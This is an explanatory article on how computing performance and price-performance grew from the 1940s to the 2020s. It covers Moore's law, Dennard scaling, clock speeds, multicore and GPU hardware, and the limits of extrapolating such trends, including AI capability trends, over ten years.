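# Growth in computing since the 1980s and how far such trends can be extended ten years ahead

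## Growth rates, doubling times and what it means to extend a trend

Computers have become faster and cheaper at a roughly exponential pace since the 1940s. Since the 1980s the gains have also reached ordinary households, whose connections went from 300 bits a second over a telephone line to a gigabit or more. The simplest way to forecast from such a record is extrapolation, which means extending a past rate of change into the future. The best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, offered it as both a description and a prediction.

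Forecasters now apply the same method to artificial intelligence. They chart the chips and money that go into AI models, or the length of the tasks the models complete, and extend the line. How far these forecasts can be trusted depends on how well several decades of data on computing can predict the next ten years, and on whether the same is true for AI, where most of the records are far shorter.

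### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period. At a yearly growth rate g (0.5 for 50%), it multiplies by 1 + g each year and by (1 + g)ⁿ over n years. Its doubling time, the time it takes to double, is

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g),

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 50% a year this comes to 0.693 / 0.405, or about 1.7 years. Ten years hold almost six doublings of that length, so the quantity ends up about 58 times as large as it began.

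| Growth per year | Doubling time | Multiple after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 |
| 50% | 1.7 years | 58 |
| 80% | 1.2 years | 357 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

A modest error in the annual growth rate compounds into a large error in the forecast. A forecaster who expects growth of 50% a year, give or take five percentage points, has to allow for anything from 41-fold to 80-fold growth over ten years. One who assumes 30% when the true rate is 80% ends up too low by a factor of 26. An error that large is plausible. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* summarises work from 2001 by the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that computing performance improved by less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and by around 80% a year from 1980 on.

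Charts of such quantities usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line whose slope depends on the growth rate, and a reader can extend it with a ruler. The same scale makes large errors look small. The chart of computing power in Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) runs from 1 to 10¹⁵, so a forecast wrong by a factor of two misses by 2% of the chart's height.

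### Four meanings of growth in computing

People use "growth in computing" for at least four quantities, which need not grow at the same rate. The most familiar is the speed of a machine, either the best or a typical one. Nordhaus measures speed relative to a person doing arithmetic by hand, who scores one if they take seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. The best machines before the Second World War scored between 10 and 100. By 2006, computing was about two trillion times as fast as manual calculation.

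Price-performance, the amount of computing one inflation-adjusted dollar buys, can rise much faster than speed. In Nordhaus's data, the median machine of the 1980s was only twice as fast as that of the 1970s, but a unit of computing power cost about a twelfth as much. This is probably because his sample for the 1980s included small, cheap personal computers as well as mainframes.

The world's total computing capacity grows when people buy more machines as well as when technology improves. *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012) estimates that the world's installed devices could together carry out 730 trillion instructions per second in 1986 and 196 quintillion in 2007, which is 18 doublings in 21 years, or one every 14 months. The rate depends heavily on what counts as a computer. Capacity in general-purpose machines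 such as personal computers, servers and phones grew 61% a year, which would multiply it by 117 in ten years. Capacity in chips built into other devices for a single task, including graphics processors, grew 86% a year, which would multiply it by almost 500. Hilbert and López counted only three kinds of these specialised chips, so their total is an underestimate.

Tests of ordinary office machines show part of the gap between how much computers can calculate and what people can do with them. Nordhaus compared his measure with WorldBench, a set of tests published by the magazine *PC World*. From 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar rose about 490-fold on his measure and about 180-fold on WorldBench.

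The gap is wider for whole economies. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) asked whether slower progress in computing could explain why productivity growth has slowed in many countries since the mid-2000s. They found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly and that the decline slowed only from the mid-2010s. For about ten years, computing therefore kept getting cheaper at its old pace while productivity in those countries grew more slowly than before. Even a correct forecast of price-performance is not enough to predict how much anyone will gain from it.

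### Trend breaks

A trend break is a lasting change in a trend's rate of growth, which appears on a logarithmic chart as a change in the slope of a straight line. The largest one in the history of computing came during the Second World War. Before the break, Nordhaus finds gains of around 3% a year, probably close to the average for the whole economy. In the ten years after 1945, the computing that a dollar bought grew by about 57% a year. The most likely date of the break in his statistical test is 1944, but the evidence does not clearly favour that year over the years around it. He had data on more than 200 machines and six decades of hindsight, which a forecaster living through a break would not have.

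Smaller breaks followed, some raising the growth rate and others lowering it. Nordhaus publishes logarithmic growth rates, ln(1 + g), which are lower than ordinary percentages when growth is fast. Converted to ordinary percentages, his fitted rates for price-performance are 24% a year for 1975–1985, 110% for 1985–1995 and 84% after 1995. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies the amount of computing a dollar buys by about nine, and the second by about 1,700. A forecast made in 1985 by extending the previous ten years' trend would therefore have been too low by a factor of nearly 200, even though the field already had four decades of rapid and well-documented progress behind it. The acceleration after 1985 is clear in the statistics, but the slow spell before it is less certain, and Nordhaus leaves its timing and cause open.

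According to *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, all the relevant measures of performance appear to improve faster than exponentially over a long enough span, meaning that the growth rate itself slowly rises. Over a century, this smooth acceleration can look much like a few upward breaks in the trend, but the two lead to different forecasts. Smooth acceleration implies that growth will be faster in the next ten years than in the last ten, whereas a past break doesn't indicate when another will come or whether it will be upward or downward.

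### S-curves

Growth that looks exponential at first and then levels off towards a ceiling follows an S-curve. The spread of a rumour is a simple case. As Cook (2020), in *Exponential growth vs logistic growth*, explains, its speed depends both on how many people are spreading it and on how many have yet to hear it, and once most people know, the tellers mostly meet others who know already. The standard equation for this, the logistic equation, is

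dy/dt = k · y · (1 − y/L),

where y is the quantity, k its initial growth rate and L the ceiling. While y is at 1% of the ceiling, the term in brackets is 0.99 and growth is almost purely exponential. At half the ceiling, the percentage growth rate has dropped to half its initial value. This midpoint is also the inflection point: up to then each year adds more than the last, and afterwards each year adds less.

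A hypothetical example shows why this is awkward for a forecaster. Suppose three quantities start at 1 and initially grow by 50% a year. The first has no ceiling, the second has a ceiling of 10,000, and the third has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 54.6 |
| 15 | 438 | 420 | 305 |
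| 20 | 3,325 | 2,496 | 769 |

After 10 years the columns differ by at most about 5%. Measurements accurate to within 10%, which is better than most data on technology, would be too imprecise to tell the columns apart. After 20 years the largest value is more than four times the smallest. After 30 years the quantity without a ceiling has passed 190,000, while the one in the last column is still just under 1,000.

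Early data, even when carefully measured, can determine an S-curve's growth rate but barely constrain the height of its ceiling or the date of its slowdown. Far below its ceiling L, an S-curve with growth rate k and midpoint at time m is very nearly L · e^(−km) · e^(kt). The ceiling and the midpoint enter only through the product L · e^(−km), so doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves the early part of the curve practically the same. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) reports that sigmoids, another name for S-curves, often fit past data impressively but tend to forecast poorly unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it.

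In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook (2025) generated points from an S-curve with a ceiling of 1, added random noise and used a standard fitting program to estimate the ceiling. The program found no answer with 16 points from the early part of the curve, and failed again when the points reached the midpoint. Only when they extended to 88% of the ceiling did it produce estimates, which ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. The test was harsh, since the noise was about as large as many of the early values. But a commenter on Cook's post repeated the exercise with 10,000 early points and a different statistical method, and could estimate the growth rate closely but not the ceiling or midpoint.

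Fitting an S-curve to early data can make a forecast too low, so assuming an S-curve may not be the cautious choice. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) simulated 10,000 S-curves of 50 points each, with noise that grows and shrinks with the quantity, and fitted curves of the correct type to them. When the data stopped at 5% of the ceiling, roughly where the last column of the table above stands in year 10, the median estimate put the ceiling at 0.4 of its true height and the midpoint too early. The bias lasted until the data covered 30% to 40% of the rise. Another common fitting method gave a median estimate of 0.7 of the true ceiling, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from a fifth of the true ceiling to 20 times it. Wagenvoort suggests that this bias helps to explain why forecasts of solar power and electric cars have so often been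 too low. His simulations assume that the growth is an S-curve and that the forecaster knows its general form, but no one knows either of these things about a real technology.

The same ambiguity has appeared in AI. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR fitted an exponential to the time horizons of leading models since 2019. It has a doubling time of about seven months and accounts for 98% of the variation on a logarithmic scale. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to 15 of the same models, the latest from November 2025, and found an inflection point in June 2025. Their curve passes closer to the points, but they note that the comparison is loose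 because the two fits minimise different errors. METR's fit uses the logarithms of the time horizons, so a model from 2019 counts as much as a recent one, while theirs uses the time horizons themselves, so the few newest models dominate. Ge and colleagues consider continued exponential growth plausible too, and accept that data alone cannot rule out either curve. They do not claim that progress has peaked.

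Ge and colleagues also show how S-curves can combine into something that looks exponential. If a system's overall capability is the product of several components, each on its own S-curve with a different midpoint, one component can level off while another is in its steep phase and keeps the product rising. They apply this to language models, with the model's general training as one component and later training in step-by-step reasoning as another. In a simplified version, they prove that growth slows as each component passes its midpoint and stops after the last one. The long record of computing looks roughly similar, with mechanical calculators giving way to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors in turn. Extending such a trend by ten years assumes that the next components will arrive on time, including any that nobody has invented yet.

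## How shrinking transistors made processors faster until the mid-2000s

From the early 1970s until about 2005, processors became faster mainly because manufacturers kept making transistors smaller. A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. Nearly all modern chips use a type called the MOSFET, in which current flows between two terminals, the source and the drain, through a short strip of silicon called the channel. A third terminal, the gate, sits above the channel on a thin layer of insulation. When the voltage on the gate exceeds a level called the threshold voltage, the channel conducts and the switch is on. Below that level, the switch is off or almost off.

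A few transistors together make a logic gate (different from the gate of a single transistor), which performs one simple operation, such as checking whether two inputs are both on. A processor adds or compares numbers by sending signals through chains of logic gates. At each tick of the processor's clock, the chains take in new inputs, and the signals have to reach the other end before the next tick, one cycle later. Clock speed, the number of cycles per second, therefore depends on how fast a logic gate switches and how many gates a signal has to cross in one cycle.

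### Moore's law

In 1965, Gordon Moore was head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, and chips with several components on one piece of silicon were only a few years old. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five points from the years 1959 to 1964, each showing the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. Adding components spreads a chip's fixed costs but also makes a fault more likely, so at any time there is a number that minimizes the cost of each component.

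The number of components per chip had roughly doubled every year. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, a 1965 article for the magazine *Electronics*, Moore expected this rate to hold in the short term. He was less sure about the longer term but saw no reason why it should change much for at least ten years, which gave 65,000 components per chip by 1975. He based this ten-year forecast on about five years of data. He also expected the cost of a component to fall by 90% within five years.

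In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, slowed the expected pace to a doubling about every two years. Other versions exist, such as Nordhaus's revised figure of 18 months. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies the number of transistors by about 1,000, doubling every 18 months by about 100, and doubling every two years by 32.

In 1965 Moore wrote about speed as well as transistor counts. He said that smaller structures could run faster "for the same power per unit area", in a passage quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law*. The rules for achieving this became known as Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM.

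### Dennard scaling

Shortening a transistor's channel without changing anything else makes the transistor turn on at too low a voltage. The gate does not fully control the zones around the source and the drain, and in a short channel these zones take up much of the space under the gate. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) avoided this problem in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* by dividing the voltages and all dimensions, including the thickness of the insulation, by the same factor. They also multiplied by that factor the concentration of impurities, which manufacturers add to silicon to control how it conducts. Because voltage and distance shrink together, the electric field inside the transistor stays the same, and so does the speed of the electrons.

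To test the rules, they compared a conventional transistor with one five times smaller, whose channel was one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) long. After the measurements were rescaled by five, the two transistors behaved almost identically, and the threshold voltage had fallen by a factor of five, as predicted. They thought one of the matches was exact only by luck. More accurate measurements on other devices showed a small departure from the rules, with electrons moving about 10% less easily in the more heavily doped silicon.

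In practice, chip makers shrank transistors in steps, each reducing every dimension to about 0.7 of its previous length. *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling* (Borkar, 1999) works out the effects that theory predicts for each step. Borkar directed circuit research at Intel and had data on its processors to check the theory against.

When a transistor's length and width both shrink to 0.7 of their previous values, its area falls to 0.7 × 0.7, or about half, so about twice as many transistors fit on the same area of silicon. Electrons travel 30% less distance at the same speed, so the transistor switches in 0.7 of the time. The clock can then run 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as fast.

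The power that a circuit uses for switching is

P = C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance (the charge it takes up per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the frequency at which it switches. The voltage enters as a square because a higher voltage both moves more charge and gives each unit of charge more energy. The capacitance depends on the transistor's area divided by the thickness of the insulation, so it changes by a factor of (0.7 × 0.7) / 0.7, which is 0.7. The voltage also falls to 0.7, and the frequency rises to 1.43. The new power per transistor, as a share of the old, is

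0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43 ≈ 0.5.

After each shrink, a transistor uses half as much power and twice as many fit in the same area, so the power per unit of area does not change. This is the central result of Dennard scaling. For the same area, electricity and heat, a manufacturer gets twice as many switches, each 1.4 times as fast, or almost three times as much switching per second. Four shrinks would multiply switching per second about 60-fold.

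Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without something like Dennard scaling. As Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) points out, transistors give off heat, and a chip that gains more and more of them will eventually melt unless each one gives off less. Manufacturers also had to find ways to print the smaller patterns.

### Why clock speed doubled with each generation

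Under Dennard scaling, clock speed should rise by about 43% with each generation of chips. Borkar plotted the clock speeds of Intel's processors at introduction, from the 386 of the 1980s to the Pentium II of the late 1990s, and found that they had instead doubled with each generation, or every two to three years. Over four generations, growth of 43% multiplies speed by about 4, while doubling multiplies it by 16.

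Nordhaus's data on whole computers show the same surge. The median clock speed in his sample rose about 220-fold, from 8 megahertz (million cycles per second) in the 1980s to 182 megahertz in the 1990s and 1,800 megahertz in 2000–2006. The median machine's overall speed rose about 5,600-fold over the same period, so computers were also doing roughly 25 times as much work in each cycle.

Borkar ruled out the possibility that designers had gained the extra clock speed by making transistors larger than the shrink required, because the average transistor had become about 30% smaller with each generation, as the theory predicts. He attributed the extra speed mainly to two other changes.

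Designers also raised clock speeds by reducing the number of logic gates that a signal crosses in a single cycle. They used pipelining, which divides the work on an instruction into stages, so that while one instruction is in its second stage, the next is already in its first. Each stage contains a shorter chain of logic gates, so the clock can tick more often even if the transistors are no faster. Better circuit design also reduced the average delay of a gate by more than the 30% that came from shrinking. Domino logic, a fast type of circuit that many processors used, cut the delay by another 30% compared with an ordinary gate but used 50% more power.

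Each doubling of clock speed combined a factor of about 1.4 from shrinking with another factor of about 1.4 from design. The gain from pipelining was limited because a stage needs at least a few logic gates to do anything useful, and storing its result for the next stage takes up part of each cycle. If a cycle initially had time for 40 gate delays and designers cut that number by a factor of 1.4 in every generation, it would have time for about 10 after four generations and fewer than 3 after eight. A chart of clock speed alone would show steady exponential growth until shortly before this source of growth ran out.

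The faster clocks also used more power than Dennard scaling saved. If frequency doubles while voltage falls by 30%, power per transistor falls only to 0.7 × 0.7² × 2, or about 0.7, times its previous value, and power per unit area rises by 40%.

| After one shrink by a factor of 1.4 | Dennard scaling | Voltage falls, clock doubles | Voltage fixed, clock 1.4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
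| Capacitance per transistor | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1.4 | 2 |

The industry did not follow Dennard's rules from the beginning. According to Borkar, manufacturers kept the voltage constant until transistor features had shrunk to about 0.8 microns, then lowered it with each further shrink. Power rose steeply while the voltage was constant and more slowly once it began to fall. By the next generation, at 0.6 microns, chips gave off more heat per square centimetre than the heating coil of a kitchen hot plate.

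Chips were also growing by about 25% in area per generation, but new designs packed in slightly fewer transistors than the theory allowed, which held power down a little. Together, these trends would raise a processor's total power by around 60% per generation even if the voltage kept falling. Borkar calculated that a processor would go from 100 watts in 1999 to about 2,000 watts in 2010, and perhaps to 10,000 if the voltage stopped falling. He did not expect anyone to build such a chip. The calculation showed that at least one of the trends had to end within about ten years, and he recommended keeping chips small while continuing to lower the voltage.

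### Why the voltage stopped falling

Lowering the voltage was limited because a transistor is never completely off. A small current, called leakage, flows through the channel even when the gate is below the threshold voltage. Leakage falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops further below the threshold. In Borkar's calculations for a chip at 30 °C, lowering the threshold voltage by 80 millivolts multiplied the leakage by ten.

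This made it hard to keep lowering the supply voltage. A transistor is fast only if the supply voltage is well above the threshold, so the two have to fall together. Borkar started from a threshold of 450 millivolts. One full Dennard shrink would lower it by 30%, or 135 millivolts, and raise leakage about 50-fold.

He assumed a gentler reduction of 15% per generation, with leakage per unit of transistor width rising fivefold. The total width of the transistors on a chip of fixed size would grow by about 50%, so the total leakage current would rise 7.5-fold. Because the voltage would also fall, the power lost to leakage would rise about fivefold per generation, while the power used for switching stayed the same. If leakage began at 0.1% of the switching power, it would reach 12.5% after three generations and more than three times the switching power after five. Leakage also rises exponentially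 with temperature, so heat made the problem worse.

Dennard and colleagues knew about this weakness in 1974. They reported that a transistor's behaviour below its threshold voltage does not scale with its size, because it depends on temperature. In theory, dividing the absolute temperature by the same factor as the dimensions would restore the proportions. But after a single shrink by a factor of 1.4, a chip designed for room temperature would have to run at around −60 °C, and the cold would upset other parts of the scaling. They concluded that designers of chips for ordinary temperatures had to accept the problem. Their main concern was memory chips, which lose their data if too much charge leaks away. Transistors with a high threshold voltage leaked so little that processor designers could ignore the problem for another 25 years, and in 1999 Borkar wrote that leakage had not mattered much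 in the past.

By about 2005, leakage current was so large that manufacturers could no longer lower the threshold and supply voltages with each shrink. The last column of the table shows what happens when the voltage stays fixed. A transistor that is smaller and 1.4 times as fast uses as much power as the one it replaces, and twice as many fit in the same area, so the power per unit of area doubles. After four such shrinks it would be 16 times as high. Even at a constant clock speed, it would rise by about 40% per shrink, because the number of transistors doubles while the capacitance of each falls by only 30%.

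According to the chip company Rambus, manufacturers could no longer get the full gain in performance from each new generation without increasing power. Clock speeds levelled off, while transistors continued to shrink. Rambus quotes a retrospective by Mark Bohr of Intel, who accepted that Dennard's simple rules were no longer enough but pointed to new materials and transistor shapes as ways to continue.

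The physical cause of this trend break had been in print for about 30 years. A forecaster who knew of it could have predicted that clock speeds would eventually stop rising, but would have needed detailed leakage figures, like Borkar's, to estimate when. A chart of past clock speeds included neither the physical cause nor the leakage figures.

### How large the gains were

Nordhaus's record of computing ends in 2006, so it covers almost exactly the period when smaller transistors also meant faster clocks, along with the century before it. The final version includes 253 devices. No single test works for both an adding machine and a modern computer, so he used different measures for different periods and joined them into one series. He rated the oldest machines by how long they took to add numbers. He rated those from the Second World War to about 1975 with a formula that also accounts for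 memory and input and output time, and later ones with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks such as compressing a file or playing chess.

Errors could build up at each join in the chained index. To check for this, Nordhaus had a colleague run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on an ordinary Dell computer. The machine was 470 billion times as fast as a person calculating by hand, compared with 410 billion times according to the index. That difference of about 15% is tiny next to a gain of that size, although the test covers only arithmetic.

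He estimates that computing has improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since manual computing, depending on the measure. The lower figures are for speed. Cost improved by a larger factor, especially relative to wages, because an hour of work also buys much more than it did in 1850. In his detailed results, computing per dollar rose 7 trillion-fold and computing per hour of wages rose 73 trillion-fold.

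From 1982 to 2001, computing power grew 18% a year faster than implied by the version of Moore's law with a doubling every 18 months. Transistor counts therefore grew more slowly than speed during the years when clock speeds were rising fastest. Rapid progress also began long before Moore's article, in machines with vacuum tubes and separate transistors, so Dennard scaling cannot explain all of it.

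Official statistics show much slower progress. A US government price index for computers and related equipment, for 1969 to 2004, implies that a dollar bought about seven times as much after ten years. Nordhaus's figures for almost the same period imply about 160 times. Part of the gap arises because the official index tracks component prices rather than how fast the machine completes a task. Computers also came to include much besides a processor. In late 2005 an $809 Dell computer contained a $218 processor, and the price of the other parts was probably falling more slowly. Forecasts of computer prices will therefore differ greatly from forecasts of the cost of a calculation.

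Nordhaus's *The Progress of Computing* (2001), an earlier version of the study, gives the often-cited average of 55% growth a year from 1940 to 2001, or a doubling every 19 months. This average hides a jump around 1980 from less than 30% a year to about 80%. A forecast that extended the older rate through the 1980s would have been too low by a factor of about 26.

The size of that miss depends partly on which machines are in the sample and when the statistician allows the growth rate to change. In a revision with 187 machines instead of 107, Nordhaus (2002) estimated growth of 29% a year in the 1970s and 70% in the 1980s, which reduces the miss to a factor of about 16. The rates in the 2007 article reduce it to about 14, because they place the acceleration in 1985, halfway through the decade. The forecast would have been far too low in every version.

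AI Impacts noticed that the costs on Nordhaus's 2001 chart differ from those in other sources by a factor of about ten million, and suspected that the axis was mislabeled. It repeated this warning when it published the figures as a spreadsheet, *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset* (2018), and added that it had not had time to investigate.

A difference in units probably explains most of the gap. Other sources usually give the price of buying a machine of a certain speed, whereas Nordhaus gives the cost of using it for one second. In the 2001 version, he charged 10% a year for interest and 30% for depreciation, and assumed 2,000 hours (7.2 million seconds) of use a year. A machine that costs $1 to buy therefore costs 40 cents a year, or about $0.00000006 per second of use. The purchase price is 18 million times the cost per second, a difference of just over seven orders of magnitude.

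If this is right, the discrepancy doesn't affect the growth rates, because a constant factor moves a curve up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. AI Impacts found similar long-run rates in other studies. In Nordhaus's data, the number of instructions per second that a dollar buys grows tenfold about every 5 years, and in two other studies this takes 5 and 5.6 years. The study that matches Nordhaus most closely draws on much of the same data, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The factor matters far more for predicting when computing will reach a particular price. At 55% growth a year, an error of seven orders of magnitude shifts the predicted date by 37 years.

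## How computing kept growing after clock speeds levelled off

After voltages stopped falling in about 2005, smaller transistors no longer brought much faster clocks, but each shrink still fitted about twice as many transistors into the same area. Designers used the extra transistors to do more calculations at the same time. They put several processors on one chip, adapted graphics chips for general work, built circuits for multiplying matrices and switched to numbers with fewer bits. Software that could not use these changes gained little. According to O'Reilly's description of a 2018 talk by the computer architect David Patterson, standard microprocessors had improved by only 3% in the previous year. Their performance had once doubled every 18 months.

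### Several cores and Amdahl's law

A core is a processor that works through its own sequence of instructions, so a chip with eight cores can work through eight sequences at once. This makes a task faster if programmers can divide it into parts that do not depend on each other's results. The work of brightening a photograph can be divided almost perfectly, because each pixel's new value depends only on its old value. A calculation in which every step needs the result of the previous step cannot be divided at all. Most programs contain both kinds of work.

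Amdahl's law gives the gain for such a mixture. If a fraction s of the running time on one core is serial (it has to run in sequence) and programmers can divide the rest evenly among N cores, then

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes on one core and 10 of those minutes are serial, so the serial fraction s is 0.1. More cores shorten only the other 90 minutes.

| Cores | Running time | Speedup |
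|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 minutes | 1 |
| 2 | 55 minutes | 1.8 |
| 8 | 21 minutes | 4.7 |
| 32 | 12.8 minutes | 7.8 |
| 1,024 | 10.1 minutes | 9.9 |
| No limit | 10 minutes | 10 |

If the number of cores doubled every two years and nothing else changed, a one-core chip would have 32 cores after ten years and the task would run 7.8 times as fast. After another ten years the chip would have 1,024 cores, but the task would run only 27% faster than on 32, as its speed approached a ceiling.

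Amdahl's law comes from a short paper without equations. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, reported that about 40% of the instructions in real computing jobs did "housekeeping", such as moving data around, and that this share had hardly changed in ten years. He thought specialised machines might reduce it by a factor of two but were very unlikely to reduce it by a factor of three. Since housekeeping seemed to be serial, he estimated that parallel processors could multiply performance by five to seven at most. He also estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times as much hardware as one and deliver 1.8 times the performance, so performance per unit of hardware would fall.

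Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people usually use a bigger computer to run a more detailed version of a problem in the same time, rather than to run the same problem faster. Loading the program and other serial work then take about as long as before, while the parallel work grows with the machine. He and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physical simulations on 1,024 processors. The serial fractions were between 0.4% and 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives speedups of about 110 to 200. When they let the problems grow with the machine, they obtained speedups of 1,016 to 1,021, relative to the time a single processor would have needed for the larger problems.

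Amdahl's and Gustafson's formulas are both correct. Amdahl's gives the time that extra processors save on a job of fixed size, and Gustafson's gives the extra work they can do in a fixed time. Highly parallel chips therefore helped most in fields where users always want to solve larger problems, such as simulation, graphics and AI.

### Graphics processors and matrix units

A graphics processor, or GPU, applies the same few calculations to millions of pixels. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia, the dominant maker of these chips, adapted them to other work. In 2006 Nvidia replaced the separate circuits for different stages of drawing with groups of identical cores that could do a wider range of calculations. Within a group, the cores carry out the same instruction on different data. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre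 chip released in 2022, has more than 14,000 such cores.

Sharing each instruction across many calculations saves a great deal of energy. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* reports that fetching and interpreting an instruction takes 10 to 4,000 times as much energy as a simple operation such as an addition. An ordinary processor uses this energy for every instruction, whereas a GPU spreads it over many calculations. Slides by the computer architect John Hennessy give similar reasons for building specialised chips, which need less control circuitry and can drop unneeded precision.

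Most of the arithmetic in AI models consists of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. To get one entry of the result, a computer multiplies the numbers in a row of one matrix by those in a column of the other and adds up the products. No entry depends on any other, so many can be computed at the same time. Multiplying two matrices with four rows and four columns gives 16 entries, each of which takes four multiply-and-add steps, for a total of 64. In 2017 Nvidia added units called Tensor Cores, each of which could do all 64 steps in one clock cycle, while one of its ordinary cores does one step per cycle. AMD added similar units in 2020 and Intel in 2022.

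### Numbers with fewer bits

Computers store each value in a fixed number of bits, and more bits allow greater precision or a wider range. Scientific simulations often use 64 bits, but AI models tolerate much less precision. A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit one, and the circuits for it are smaller and faster. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the number of operations per second. Nvidia built 16-bit arithmetic into its hardware in 2016. In 2018 it added the ability to multiply 4-bit whole numbers, and in 2024 it added a 4-bit format that can also represent fractions.

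Using shorter numbers can add only limited growth. Going from 32 bits to 4 halves the length three times and gives about an eightfold gain, but only two more halvings are possible before each number is a single bit. Shorter numbers are also less accurate.

Charts that mix number formats can make hardware progress look much faster than it was. In 2024 Nvidia presented a 1,000-fold gain in AI computing over eight years, a version of Huang's law, which is named after the company's chief executive. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the chart starts with 16-bit arithmetic and ends with 4-bit arithmetic. The final figure also assumes that the chip can skip zeros in the data, which at best doubles its speed. Without the fourfold gain from shorter numbers and the twofold gain from skipping zeros, the increase is about 130-fold. That is still a doubling about every 14 months, but much of it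 came from the one-time introduction of Tensor Cores.

The speed of Nvidia's best chips in 64-bit arithmetic, the most precise kind, peaked in 2022 and has since fallen, probably because the company devoted the transistors to the less precise formats that AI uses. Growth across the same chips would therefore look quite different to a scientist who needs 64-bit arithmetic than to a company training a language model.

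### Two measures of price-performance

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It found that the number of 32-bit operations per second a dollar buys doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. That is about 17-fold growth per decade, or 13-fold to 22-fold across the interval.

The estimated growth in price-performance depends on which chips are included. Price-performance doubled every 2.07 years for 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train notable AI models, and every 2.95 years for the chips that offered the best value each month. Epoch AI suspected that the faster growth came partly from laboratories moving to better GPUs over time, and preferred the estimate for the full sample. It considered a doubling time below two years implausible for the period.

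In a 2026 analysis of AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI found that price-performance grew 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At 49% a year, price-performance doubles every 1.7 years and would grow 54-fold in ten years. Across the interval, the ten-year growth would range from 22-fold to 159-fold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave the rate as 49% a year in November 2026.

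The two results are compatible because the studies measure different things. The older study counts every GPU model equally, regardless of sales, and includes home graphics cards as well as data-centre chips. The newer one covers 24 AI chips, including some that are not GPUs, and weights each by quarterly spending on it. Its average can therefore rise when buyers switch to a better chip, even if no new one comes out.

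The two studies also use different units. The older one counts only 32-bit operations, so it leaves out the 16-bit matrix units of 2017. The newer one multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format. Under this measure, a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores the same, which removes most of the gain from shorter numbers. The prices are also not fully comparable. Epoch AI estimated what customers paid for Nvidia's chips, but it used procurement costs for Google's and Amazon's because those companies design chips mainly for their own data centres. This makes Google's and Amazon's chips look cheaper than they would be to an outside buyer.

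Recent growth was also uneven. From 2023 to mid-2024, price-performance grew by only 6% a year. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The two main Blackwell models, the GB200 and GB300, offered about 1.8 and 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price. They accounted for about 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 79% a year later. Once nearly all buyers have switched, average price-performance can't rise much further until a better chip is available.

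Extending the slow spell for ten years gives growth of 1.8-fold, while extending the fast spell gives about 1,000-fold. The 49% rate averages over both, but it is based on 12 quarters and one major change of generation. Its confidence interval comes from resampling those quarters, so it covers uncertainty about the past rate but not the possibility that the trend will change.

A longer comparison gives the figure some support, although it covers only two chips. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, and performs about 200 times as well. Price-performance therefore rose 37-fold in roughly nine years, which is also 49% a year.

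### How Nvidia's data-centre chips changed

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025 and fitted an exponential trend to each characteristic. They also fitted trends to the fastest chip of each year.

| Characteristic | Growth per year, all chips | Doubling time | Multiple after ten years | Growth per year, fastest chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
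| 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.4 years | 127 | 69% |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.3 years | 8.2 | 30% |
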